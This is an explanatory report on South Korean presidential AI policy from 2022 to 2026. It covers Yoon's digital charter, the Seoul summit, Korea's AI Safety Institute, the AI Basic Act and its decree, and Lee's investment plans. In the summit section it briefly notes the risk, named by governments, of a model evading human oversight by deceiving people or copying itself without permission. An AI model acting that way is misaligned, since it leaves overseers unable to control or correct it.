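# South Korean presidents on AI: Yoon Suk Yeol and Lee Jae-myung

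## Yoon's digital charter, the Seoul summit and new AI institutions, 2022 to 2024

Both of South Korea's elected presidents since May 2022 have made artificial intelligence a central theme of their policy. Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, took office on 10 May 2022. He declared martial law on 3 December 2024. The National Assembly, the country's parliament, impeached him on 14 December, which suspended him from office, and the Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025. Lee Jae-myung, until then the opposition leader, won the election of 3 June 2025 and took office the next day.

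The president appoints and directs ministers, sends parliament the yearly budget proposal and issues the decrees that fill in the details of laws. Parliament passes the laws and has the final vote on the budget. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) handles most AI policy, drafting bills, funding research and enforcing the rules. Yoon's party never had a majority in parliament, and nearly everything he did about AI could be done without one: speeches, a charter, a summit, a committee and a research institute.

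### Two speeches in New York

On 21 September 2022 Yoon gave a speech under the title "New York Initiative" at a forum with New York University. Yoon (2022), in *Keynote Address by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the Digital Vision Forum*, argued that digital technology had spread so far through politics, the economy and culture that the world needed "a new level of digital order" to protect freedom, solidarity and human rights. He wanted equal access to data, a digital economy that no class monopolises, support for developing countries and a framework of voluntary norms. The speech, given ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, is short and rather abstract, and it mentions AI in only one sentence, on humans and machines living side by side.

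Yoon took the idea to foreign audiences over the following year. *디지털 권리장전 해설서* (2024), MSIT's plain-language guide to the resulting charter, traces the stops. At Davos in January 2023 he promised a "Digital Bill of Rights". At Harvard in April he added that the new order had to look after the weak. In Paris in June he set out seven directions for digital rules, including free trade in digital assets and appropriate regulation of risks, and proposed an international organisation to work on the norms.

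Yoon returned to New York University on 21 September 2023, and this time he opened his speech with generative AI. In *Keynote address by President Yoon Suk Yeol*, Yoon (2023) set out five principles. Digital technology should expand human freedom. Everyone should have an equal chance to compete and should share in the benefits. AI should not endanger individuals or society, and people should be told promptly about its risks. Innovation should continue, with state support. Countries should work together, above all to help people with little digital access.

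Yoon spoke of voluntary norms in the first speech, in 2022, but in 2023 he wanted governments to build and operate a "regulatory system". In the same speech he also called for removing rules that stifle innovation, without explaining how to tell the two kinds of rule apart.

### The Digital Bill of Rights

Four days later, on 25 September 2023, MSIT presented the Digital Bill of Rights to the cabinet and the public. Its full title is *Charter on the Values and Principles for a Digital Shared Prosperity Society*. The phrase "shared prosperity" came from a research project that had sketched four possible futures, based on whether the country puts innovation or stability first and whether many people or only a few benefit. According to the ministry's commentary, 62.3% of respondents in a public survey picked innovation with broad benefits, and 27.4% picked a slower society that puts safety and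 equality first. The ministry also held 14 meetings with young people, companies, scholars and others, and took comments online.

The government declares in the preamble that new technology requires new norms, calls enjoying digital technology a universal right, and invites the rest of the world to join. Chapter 1 (Articles 1 to 5) gives each of Yoon's five principles its own article, and the other five chapters explain them in detail.

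Chapter 2, on freedom and rights, contains the most concrete provisions. Under Article 10, anyone may demand a non-digital alternative in the public domain. MSIT interprets this as entitling people to service by telephone or in person from government offices and from the public bodies that supply energy, transport and water. To explain the need for this, the ministry cites surveys in which 64.2% of older people had trouble with self-service kiosks and 85% of kiosks were unusable from a wheelchair. Article 11 covers safe work on digital platforms and a right to rest away from digital connections.

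Chapter 3 covers fair access: competition, digital assets, digital literacy, public data and the social safety net. Chapter 4 covers safety. Article 18 says that digital risks must be prevented and managed, and that information about them must be disclosed in a form people can understand, but it does not say who must do this. In the commentary, MSIT suggests that this could mean legal duties for those who create or manage a risk, with penalties for breaches. Its examples are fires in data centres, hacking, and faults in self-driving cars and robots. These are very different from the risks ministers would discuss in Seoul in May 2024, which included chemical weapons and loss of human oversight.

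Chapter 5 is about promoting innovation. Article 23 calls for regulation that respects private-sector autonomy and for the improvement of unreasonable rules. The ministry explains, as Yoon's speech did not, that improving regulation can also mean tightening it where a new technology endangers people. Chapter 6 commits states to limiting environmental damage, narrowing the digital gap between countries and building common norms.

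Article 13 of the charter protects digital assets that result from personal investment and effort, but it leaves open whether a picture or song from a generative model counts. Asia Business Daily's *Government Announces 'Digital Bill of Rights'* reported that Vice Minister Park Yun-kyu called this "a different issue" at the launch and pointed to the culture ministry, which was reviewing copyright for AI training and AI output. MSIT's commentary only describes a case in the United States, where the copyright office had protected just the human contribution to a comic made with an image generator. Park also had no answer yet on which ministry should lead digital policy overall.

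The charter's larger weakness is that it binds nobody. Lee Jae-lim pointed this out within weeks in a Korea JoongAng Daily report, *Gov't hopes 'Digital Bill of Rights' will set global standard*. Park replied that the charter should guide lawmakers and companies much as the constitution guides the courts. That comparison overstates the charter's force, because a court can strike down a law that breaks the constitution, while no citizen can go to court over Article 10.

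A better defence of the charter is that the government planned to follow it with policies and laws. Yoon told his ministers to base their AI and digital policies on it, and MSIT announced that it would prepare specific laws, including one on AI. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, but that is not evidence that the charter shaped the act.

### The AI Seoul Summit

Britain had held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced models. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second on 21 and 22 May 2024. Yoon and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, led a video meeting of leaders on the first day, and ministers met in Seoul on the second.

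Yoon (2024) widened the agenda in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* by adding two goals to safety. The first was innovation through free and open research, and the second was inclusivity, by which he meant that people should benefit from AI wherever they live and whatever they earn. Both goals have precedents in the charter's five principles, which he cited in the speech. He also promised that South Korea would open its own AI safety institute.

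In *The AI Seoul Summit*, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw "some merit" in the criticism that the new topics diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive. Attendance and press coverage were also down. Still, they saw real results, chiefly the growing number of government AI safety institutes and an agreement that these would cooperate. The summit texts partly support their assessment, because the most specific passages on safety go well beyond general concern.

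Four documents came out of the two days. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the full texts of the three that governments signed. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They affirmed that safety, innovation and inclusivity are related goals, supported the creation of safety institutes and wanted their different systems of AI rules to work together. The declaration has no deadline or measurable target, so it contains little that a signer could break. It also does not set up the international organisation that Yoon had proposed in Paris.

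The same eleven signers attached the Seoul Statement of Intent on AI safety science as an annex. In it they said they hoped to form an international network of institutes, and listed possible steps such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building tests together. These plans have held up fairly well. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and the scientific report on AI risks that the signers backed is still being published. KDI's *'2026 International AI Safety Report' Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026) records a meeting in May 2026 at which the British embassy in Seoul and two partner institutes presented the new edition to Korean experts.

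Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement on the second day, among them India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that China took part in the talks in person, but China is not on the list of signers. The ministers said a model could pose severe risks by helping someone outside government make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which such risks become severe, and to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. That summit, held in Paris in February 2025, adopted no shared thresholds, so the commitment went unmet.

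The companies promised more than the governments did. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the Chinese developer Zhipu, and two Korean firms, the internet company Naver and Samsung Electronics. Four more joined later. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) preserves, is voluntary. Each company was to

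- test its most advanced models for severe risks before releasing them,
- define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and say what it would do on reaching that level,
- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level,
- publish a framework setting all this out before the summit in France.

By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty signers, including Naver, had frameworks listed in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which is maintained by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices, and IBM had summarised its existing practices. METR listed nothing from the other six: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI from China, Mistral from France, Inflection AI from the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi. According to the November 2025 update of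 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, when the deadline was weeks away or already past.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawing on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The scores were low, which they concede may be natural in so young a field. They also found the wording too vague to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

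The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came near their red lines. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. Zhipu, now Z.ai, had still not published a framework. The Seoul text partly supports the companies, since it allows their approaches to evolve if they explain the changes publicly. But the strongest commitment signed in Seoul, to hold back a model whose risks a company cannot control, has no exception for what competitors do.

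### The presidential committee and the top-three goal

Four months after the summit, Yoon had shifted his emphasis to economic rivalry. On 26 September 2024 he opened the Presidential Committee on AI at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul, where the program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He had announced the committee that April, along with a programme for AI chips.

Yoon chaired the body himself. The Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024) lists the other members as thirty experts from outside government, ten ministers, the president's senior secretary for science and technology, and a deputy director of the National Security Office. The vice chairman was Yeom Jaeho, president of Taejae University, who had also chaired the consultations on the Digital Bill of Rights. The five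 subcommittees covered safety and trust, technology, industry and the public sector, talent and infrastructure, and law.

At the opening, Yoon declared that South Korea would become one of the world's top three AI powers by 2027, the year his term was due to end. According to Asia Business Daily's *Yoon "Leap to Top 3 AI Powers by 2027"*, he argued that third place was "not impossible" because experts already placed the country in a leading group of six, with the United States, China, Singapore, France and Britain. The United States and China were far ahead, so the others were in effect competing for third place. Yoon did not name a ranking to measure the goal by, and rankings of national AI strength differ a good deal depending on whether they count models, patents, money or researchers.

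The money was to come largely from business. Kwak Noh-jung, the chief executive of the memory-chip maker SK Hynix, presented the private sector's investment plans, which the government put at a total of 65 trillion won through 2027. The presidential office's account of the meeting mentions the plans but not the sum. These were companies' intentions, and some of the money would presumably have gone into chips and data centres even without a committee. The government promised a National AI Computing Center, funded with public and private money, and Yoon said he would reform copyright and privacy rules to protect core values without hindering innovation.

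Yoon chaired the committee for less than three months before his impeachment. Lee's government replaced it with a new committee in September 2025 but kept the top-three goal in its action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026).

### The AI Safety Institute

The institute Yoon had promised at the summit opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, inside the state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). Its director is Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University. His term runs to 11 November 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director*.

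To reassure companies, Kim told reporters on opening day that Korea AISI would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Institute Director*. He described its job as helping Korean firms reduce risks that could hold them back abroad. That day, companies, universities and research bodies signed up to a consortium that works with the institute. This ambition is narrower than the one Yoon described at the summit, where the institute was to be part of a global safety network. The two are compatible, though, because a Korean company that wants to sell abroad needs to know which tests other countries will expect. The institute cannot order a test or stop a release. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, MSIT's minister has overall responsibility for running the institute and for enforcing the AI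 Basic Act.

Korea AISI's *Organization* lists three research sections. The first handles policy, foreign partners and AI risks to national security. The second classifies risks, develops safety frameworks and carries out evaluations, and the third does more basic research. The institute is small. About 30 of its researchers attended a workshop in January 2026, so it has at least roughly that many staff.

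Yoon declared martial law six days after the institute opened. Lee Jae-myung saw the announcement on television and thought AI must have generated the video, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations*. The institute kept working after Yoon's fall, and its contacts with the United States have since become more concrete.

The January 2026 workshop is the best example. Korea AISI's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026) records that eleven Americans from the State Department, two national laboratories and the US government's centre for AI standards came to Pangyo from 26 to 29 January. They discussed how language models and AI agents change the threat from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and spent much of the time on biology. The workshop followed a meeting at Livermore in California in August 2025. It was close to what the leaders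 had in mind in the Statement of Intent, although both governments that signed the statement had left office by then.

The institute's other work in 2026 has been lighter. In March it published an official Korean edition of the 2025 international safety report, *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026), with Korean legal and technical examples added. It also issues a quarterly forecast, for which it identifies the most central terms in news coverage of AI safety and then has experts write scenarios. In the fifth forecast, announced in September in *다섯 번째 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발표* (2026), the most central term was "AI safety institute", ahead of Anthropic. The researchers warned that the ranking reflects their own interests and the news they choose to monitor. It may be a useful guide to what Korean officials are reading about, but it is no substitute for testing models.

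## The AI Basic Act, from its passage in December 2024 to enforcement under Lee

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching Yoon. Unlike his earlier AI projects, the act needed a vote in parliament.

### Nineteen bills and two acting presidents

Members of the Assembly first proposed a general AI law in July 2020, almost two years before Yoon took office, but none passed before the April 2024 election. Members of the new Assembly then filed new bills, and the science and ICT committee merged 19 of them. According to the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, 12 came from opposition members, five from Yoon's People Power Party and two from sponsors from both sides.

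According to MSIT's announcement of the vote, the science committee approved the merged bill on 26 November 2024, the judiciary committee on 17 December and the full Assembly on 26 December. The news site Seoulz reports 260 votes in favour in the full Assembly. Yoon had declared martial law on 3 December and the Assembly had impeached him on 14 December, so Prime Minister Han Duck-soo was acting president for both December votes. The Assembly impeached Han as well on 27 December, and the finance minister, Choi Sang-mok, became acting president. Choi had the power to veto the bill but did not use it, and the government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025.

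Yoon deserves part of the credit for the Act. His science minister, Yoo Sang-im, welcomed it as a milestone toward the top-three goal, and Articles 7 and 12 gave a legal basis to the presidential committee and the safety institute that Yoon had set up. But Yoon was already suspended from office when the Act passed and did not sign it, and most of the bills behind it came from the opposition, which Lee led.

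### What the Act contains

Most of the Act is about helping the industry. The official contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) has 17 articles on developing AI and fostering the industry, and 10 on ethics and trust. The science minister must draw up a national AI plan every three years (Article 6). Other articles let the government fund research, training data, small firms, start-ups, specialists and data centres.

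The duties apply to "AI business operators", meaning those who develop AI and those who offer products or services built on it. They also apply to foreign companies whose activities affect the Korean market or Korean users. Article 4 exempts AI used only for defence or national security. Unlike the European Union's AI Act, the Korean Act bans no use of AI outright, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* points out.

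The strictest duties apply to high-impact AI. A system has to be capable of seriously affecting life, safety or basic rights, and someone has to use it in a listed area. The translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives these areas:

- energy supply, drinking water and nuclear facilities,
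- health care and medical devices,
- analysis of faces, fingerprints and other biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests,
- decisions with a large effect on a person's rights, such as hiring and loans,
- transport vehicles, facilities and systems,
- government decisions that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service,
- assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school.

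The president can add further areas by decree. The table sets out the main duties and what happens to a company that breaks them.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31(1) | Providers of high-impact or generative AI | Tell users in advance that the product uses AI | Fine |
| 31(2) and (3) | Providers of generative AI | Label the output, and label realistic fakes so that users clearly recognise them | Corrective order, then a fine for ignoring it |
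| 32 | Operators of high-performance AI | Assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life, monitor incidents, report to MSIT | Corrective order, then a fine for ignoring it |
| 34 | Providers of high-impact AI | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide human oversight, keep records | Corrective order, then a fine for ignoring it |
| 36 | Larger foreign operators with no office in South Korea | Appoint a domestic representative | Fine |

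Before the duties in Article 34 apply, Article 33 requires providers to check for themselves whether their system is high-impact. They can ask MSIT to confirm the answer. Under Article 35, they should also try to assess the system's effect on basic rights. This is optional, but public bodies must give preference to products that have undergone such an assessment, so companies that sell to the government have a reason to do one.

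The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about 20,000 dollars. The EU can fine a company up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide turnover for the worst breaches of its law. The Korean fine is trivial for a large developer, and a corrective order to change or suspend a service would cost it far more.

### What Lee's government decided in the decree

The Assembly left most thresholds to the enforcement decree, and so to whoever would be president by the time the Act took effect. MSIT planned to publish a draft by June 2025 but missed that date, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The ministry released a first draft on 8 September and opened a formal consultation on a revised one on 12 November. MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025) reports that public comments focused on who counts as an AI business, transparency, safety,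 the procedure for confirming high-impact AI, and the duties that come with it.

On 24 December the ministry announced that it would keep the draft largely as it was. It also rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). Lee signed the decree on 21 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*), and it took effect with the Act the next day. Much of the English commentary describes one of the drafts and is now wrong on a few points.

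The safety duties in Article 32 apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations in total. The English text of the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mistakenly adds "per second" after the number in one place. A top AI chip performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so reaching 10^26 a second would take about a hundred billion chips.

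Training takes about six operations for every parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Two of the six go into making a prediction and four into working out how to improve it. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, that comes to

6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations.

This total is just below the Korean threshold of 10^26 but nine times the EU's threshold of 10^25, above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. If trained on about 17 trillion tokens, the same model would cross the Korean threshold too. But many very large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If 50 billion of the trillion parameters were active at a time, the total would be 4.5 × 10^24, below both thresholds. MSIT defended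 its choice by citing American practice, including a California law that also uses 10^26.

A model above the 10^26 threshold is still exempt unless it also uses the most advanced technology and could affect people's basic rights broadly and seriously. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports that MSIT's final rules require all three conditions. In January 2026 the government believed that no model in the world met them, according to Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The EU had applied safety duties to the largest general-purpose models since August 2025, so officials were exaggerating when they called Korea's duties a world first. Two of the three conditions are matters of judgement, so a developer whose model is well past 10^26 could still argue that the duties don't apply to it.

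The government narrowed the Act considerably through its reading of "high-impact AI". If a person takes part in the final decision, MSIT regards the system as controllable and does not count it as high-impact. In January 2026 officials knew of no service in the country that qualified, though they thought fully self-driving vehicles might later. A bank can therefore use software to recommend which loans to refuse without falling into the category, as long as an employee makes the decision. This test looks weak, because an employee who approves every recommendation within seconds might satisfy it.

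Under the November draft, a company that wants the ministry's opinion on its system gets an answer within 30 days, or 60 if the ministry extends the period. A company that has already met similar duties under another law, such as the one on digital medical products, does not have to meet them again.

**Firms that only use AI.** The Act exempts users. A design studio that makes a poster with an image generator is a user, so it has no duty to label the poster. A person who posts a deepfake online also breaks no duty under this Act, although other laws may apply. But a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model and offers it to customers is an AI business operator and must comply. Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* records that MSIT spelled out this distinction in the final transparency guidelines, which changed more than any other guidelines during the consultation.

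Labelling requirements also depend on where the output goes. A logo or a notice at login is enough inside a chatbot or a game. If users can download or share the output, it needs either a mark that people can see or hear, or a notice combined with a machine-readable mark. Deepfakes must carry a clearly recognisable label.

**Domestic representatives.** A foreign company without a Korean office has to appoint a representative if it meets any one of these conditions:

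- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year,
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year,
- an average of at least a million Korean users a day over the last three months of the year,
- a fine for ignoring an order from MSIT to stop or correct a violation.

The last condition is new. In the November draft, a ministry request for data after an incident was enough, so a small foreign firm now has to do considerably more before it needs a representative. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US government's guide for exporters, confirms the final list.

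### The grace period

Accounts of the grace period differ, mostly because MSIT changed its plan. In September 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily, it planned to investigate companies and issue corrective orders during the first year, but not to fine anyone. In November it still promised to delay only fines. With the final rules in January 2026, it also delayed investigations, except in extreme cases such as deaths or human rights violations.

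The delay covers both investigations and fines, according to MLex's summary of the ministry's official statement. Shin & Kim, who link to the press release, say the same and add that it covers corrective orders. Summaries that mention only fines, such as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), match the earlier plan. The duties have applied since 22 January 2026, so a company that fails to label its output is breaking the law, but the ministry will normally not investigate or punish it during the delay.

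MSIT runs a help desk where companies can ask questions anonymously. Jo Byeo-ri (2026) reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that the desk had received 461 online queries by late September 2026, 212 of them about transparency. Eight months after the Act took effect, companies were still unsure how to label AI output and what counts as high-impact AI.

### Too strict or too weak?

Start-ups were the first to object. The Startup Alliance, a Korean support organisation, surveyed 101 AI start-ups shortly before the Act took effect, and 98% said they were unprepared. The ministry was partly to blame, since it published the final guidelines one day before the Act came into force. The survey did not measure how much compliance would cost the companies.

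Start-ups were especially afraid of investigations under Article 40. They argued that a single investigation could cripple a young company and that a competitor could trigger one by filing a complaint. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reports that the ministry offered exceptions shortly before or after Lee took office. The November draft included such exceptions, letting MSIT drop a case when it already has enough evidence or when a complaint was made for improper reasons. The grace period then removed nearly all of the immediate risk.

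American industry raised similar objections. The technology companies' lobby CCIA (2025) wanted more precise definitions and changes to the rules on transparency and high-impact AI. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, argued that parliament should amend the Act itself because a decree cannot fix broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers". That point has some force, because training compute is easy to count but a crude measure of what a model can do.

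Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, took the opposite view of the September draft, arguing in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the law would have little effect. His case later became stronger, because the September plan had at least included investigations by the ministry. Yang Seung-yeop, writing for the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs in 2025, likewise concluded that the Act combines European protection of rights with American support for industry but leans towards industry.

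The National Human Rights Commission, a state watchdog, objected that the decree did not define high-impact AI clearly and would leave the people most at risk unprotected. Civil society groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, added that the "users" whom the Act protects are often hospitals, banks and public offices, not the patients or loan applicants affected. They also criticised the Act for banning no uses of AI and for exempting systems with a human in the loop. They seem to be right about the exemption, since the government could not name one domestic service in the high-impact category.

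The ministry has answered both sides by saying it wanted a minimum to build on. "It passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going," said Kim Kyeong-man, the official in charge of AI policy. This is a fair answer to those who want a finished law, but it does not help a patient or job applicant whom the current rules do not cover. The two sides' complaints can both be valid, since vague rules can cost a small company a lot in legal advice and still give the public little protection.

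Members of Lee's party have also pressed for more attention to safety. Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party lawmaker, obtained figures showing that MSIT planned to spend over 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027, and less than 30 billion on safety and trust. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (Park Jong-jin, 2026) put the gap at 224 to one. Safety research costs far less than data centres, so equal spending would not be expected, but the smaller sum has to cover a lot of work.

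### Amendments, ethics principles and the question of fines

Parliament passed amendments to the Act on 30 December 2025, before the Act had taken effect. Some changes, including a reorganisation of the National AI Strategy Committee, applied from 22 January 2026. The rest needed a revised decree, which the government approved on 14 July 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). These remaining changes came into force on 21 July.

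Since then, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when buying, and the government can help "AI-vulnerable" people with access to AI services. The ministry's draft defined this group broadly. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) mentions jobseekers, women returning from a career break, farmers, fishers and employees of small firms outside the capital region. The reasoning was that people who cannot afford the best AI will fall behind. A further amendment, which Newspim reported in October 2026, requires those who build training data in state-funded projects to supply it to a public platform called AI Hub. These changes expand support for AI and access to it without changing the safety duties.

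On 24 August 2026 MSIT published the national AI ethics principles that Article 27 provides for. They name three values: human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity. Under these are seven principles: human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. They advise, for example, that AI should support human judgement instead of replacing it, and that developers should guard against excessive reliance on automated systems.

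Like Yoon's Digital Bill of Rights, the principles are not legally binding. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, that they declare values and that their effect will depend on how each industry applies them. An industry official said that developers have to do what the principles describe anyway. The ministry has promised worked examples and checklists for particular sectors, which would be more useful to companies than the principles alone.

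In November the National AI Strategy Committee decided that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones, with a separate law for defence and security, according to Kim Dong-won (2026) in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. Ha Jung-woo, the committee's standing vice-chair, said the aim was to make the rules predictable for companies and reassuring for the public, the Electronic Times reported.

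Companies still do not know when fines will begin. The promised minimum grace period of one year ends on 22 January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it, depending on international standards and the market. By early December 2026 the government had not announced a decision. MSIT is also rewriting its guidelines on high-impact AI. It hopes to finish in January 2027 but has given itself until the middle of the year, according to 서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The ministry would find it hard to justify fining companies under guidelines it is still revising, so an extension seems likely, at least for high-impact AI.

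## Lee's top-three pledge, the money and the officials in charge

Lee Jae-myung opened his presidential campaign with AI. On 14 April 2025 he visited FuriosaAI, a Korean designer of AI chips, and promised "an era of 100 trillion won" (about 70 billion dollars) in AI investment. According to *AI takes center stage as candidates unveil plans*, he also promised at least 50,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run large AI models, and a "Korean version of ChatGPT" free for everyone. He called the larger aim an "AI Basic Society", which BizHankook, a Korean business news site, explained as a digital welfare state in which everyone, rather than a small group of owners, benefits from AI.

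Lee took much of this over from Yoon, including the top-three goal and the presidential committee, which he promised to strengthen. In a plan of 20 February 2025, MSIT had already proposed more computing power, a world-class Korean model and more training for specialists. Lee added far more public money and the free service for all citizens. Under Lee, MSIT set 2030 as the date for reaching the top three; Yoon's target had been 2027.

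Lee's main opponent, Kim Moon-soo of the People Power Party, also promised 100 trillion won. Ahn Cheol-soo, a software entrepreneur and lawmaker in Kim's party, nevertheless mocked Lee for wanting "public, free, and unconditional investment", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Cheol-soo*.

The free service has since become less certain. In September 2026 Ha Jung-woo, by then the working head of Lee's AI committee, suggested that the state hand out vouchers at first. People would pay 1,000 or 2,000 won, about a dollar, once they found the services useful, according to Money Today's *Ha Jeong-woo*.

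### Where the 100 trillion won comes from

The 100 trillion won is a five-year target for combined public and private investment. MSIT told Lee's transition planners on 18 June 2025 that it would spend about 16.1 trillion won of public money on AI over that period, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"AI Highway" to Be Built Nationwide*. In August the planners set aside 25 trillion won for AI within a five-year agenda of 210 trillion. If the state budget supplied that 25 trillion, the other 75 trillion would have to come from companies, banks and state-backed funds.

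People easily confuse the pledge with the National Growth Fund, because Lee originally promised 100 trillion won for that as well. The Korea Times' *Gov't expands national growth fund to $120 bil. to boost AI* (2025) reported that the government raised the fund to 150 trillion won on 10 September 2025. According to the Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025), half comes from a state-backed fund that sells bonds and is managed by the Korea Development Bank, and half from banks, pension funds and other private investors. Only part of the money is for AI, because the fund also finances computer chips, biotechnology, batteries, hydrogen, defence and several other industries. Some of the AI money presumably also counts towards the 100 trillion won pledge, so adding the two totals would count it twice.

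Unlike ordinary spending, the fund also buys shares and makes loans, some at around 2% interest, and is meant to get money back. The government directly contributed only 1 trillion won for 2026. That money absorbs losses first, to make the fund safer for private investors.

### The yearly budgets

Government budget money is easier to follow. Yoon So-jin is a reporter for the news site iNews24.

South Korea's AI budget rose from 3.3 trillion won in 2025 to 10.1 trillion won in 2026, according to Yoon So-jin's *'AI 3대 강국' 가시권 진입 성과* (2026). Lee called the 2026 budget plan "the first national budget for the AI era".

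Of the 10.1 trillion won, about 7.5 trillion pays for GPUs, research, graduate schools and the like, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Record-High 10.1 Trillion Won for AI*. The other 2.6 trillion is for introducing AI into industry, public services and daily life. The government applies the term "AI" broadly here. One programme supports 300 everyday products, including mirrors that analyse skin and devices that interpret a newborn's cries.

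The government proposed 21.3 trillion won for 2027. Lee told parliament on 2 November 2026 that this was "nearly twice this year's amount" and would go to AI and three "megaprojects": semiconductors, data centres and physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines (AsiaOne's *South Korea's Lee vows to make bold AI investment* (2026)). The sum is more than twice the 10.1 trillion won budgeted for AI in 2026, so Lee was evidently comparing it with a larger 2026 total. The 2027 figure includes support for chip production sites (Financial News' *Lee administration to set record 821 trillion won budget next year* (2026)), so spending on AI in the 2026 budget's narrower sense may have grown much less.

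Money actually spent is the smallest category, and GPUs are the clearest example. Yoon So-jin reports that the government used 1.46 trillion won from an extra budget to obtain 13,000 GPUs early. Parliament approved that budget on 1 May 2025, a month before Lee's election. The 2026 budget set aside another 2.08 trillion won for 15,000 more. The two budgets work out at roughly 110 to 140 million won per GPU, so all 50,000 would cost 6 or 7 trillion won, which the state can afford. The much larger figure of 260,000 GPUs that Korean media often quote is a supply promise from Nvidia.

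In August 2025 the government said it would fund its whole agenda with 116 trillion won from spending cuts and 94 trillion from higher revenue. Experts thought this unrealistic without higher taxes, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't AI initiative faces financing questions* (2025). Worldwide demand for AI chips then raised Samsung's and SK Hynix's profits, which increased tax receipts. The government expects revenue to rise 30% in 2027 and the deficit to shrink to 0.1% of GDP.

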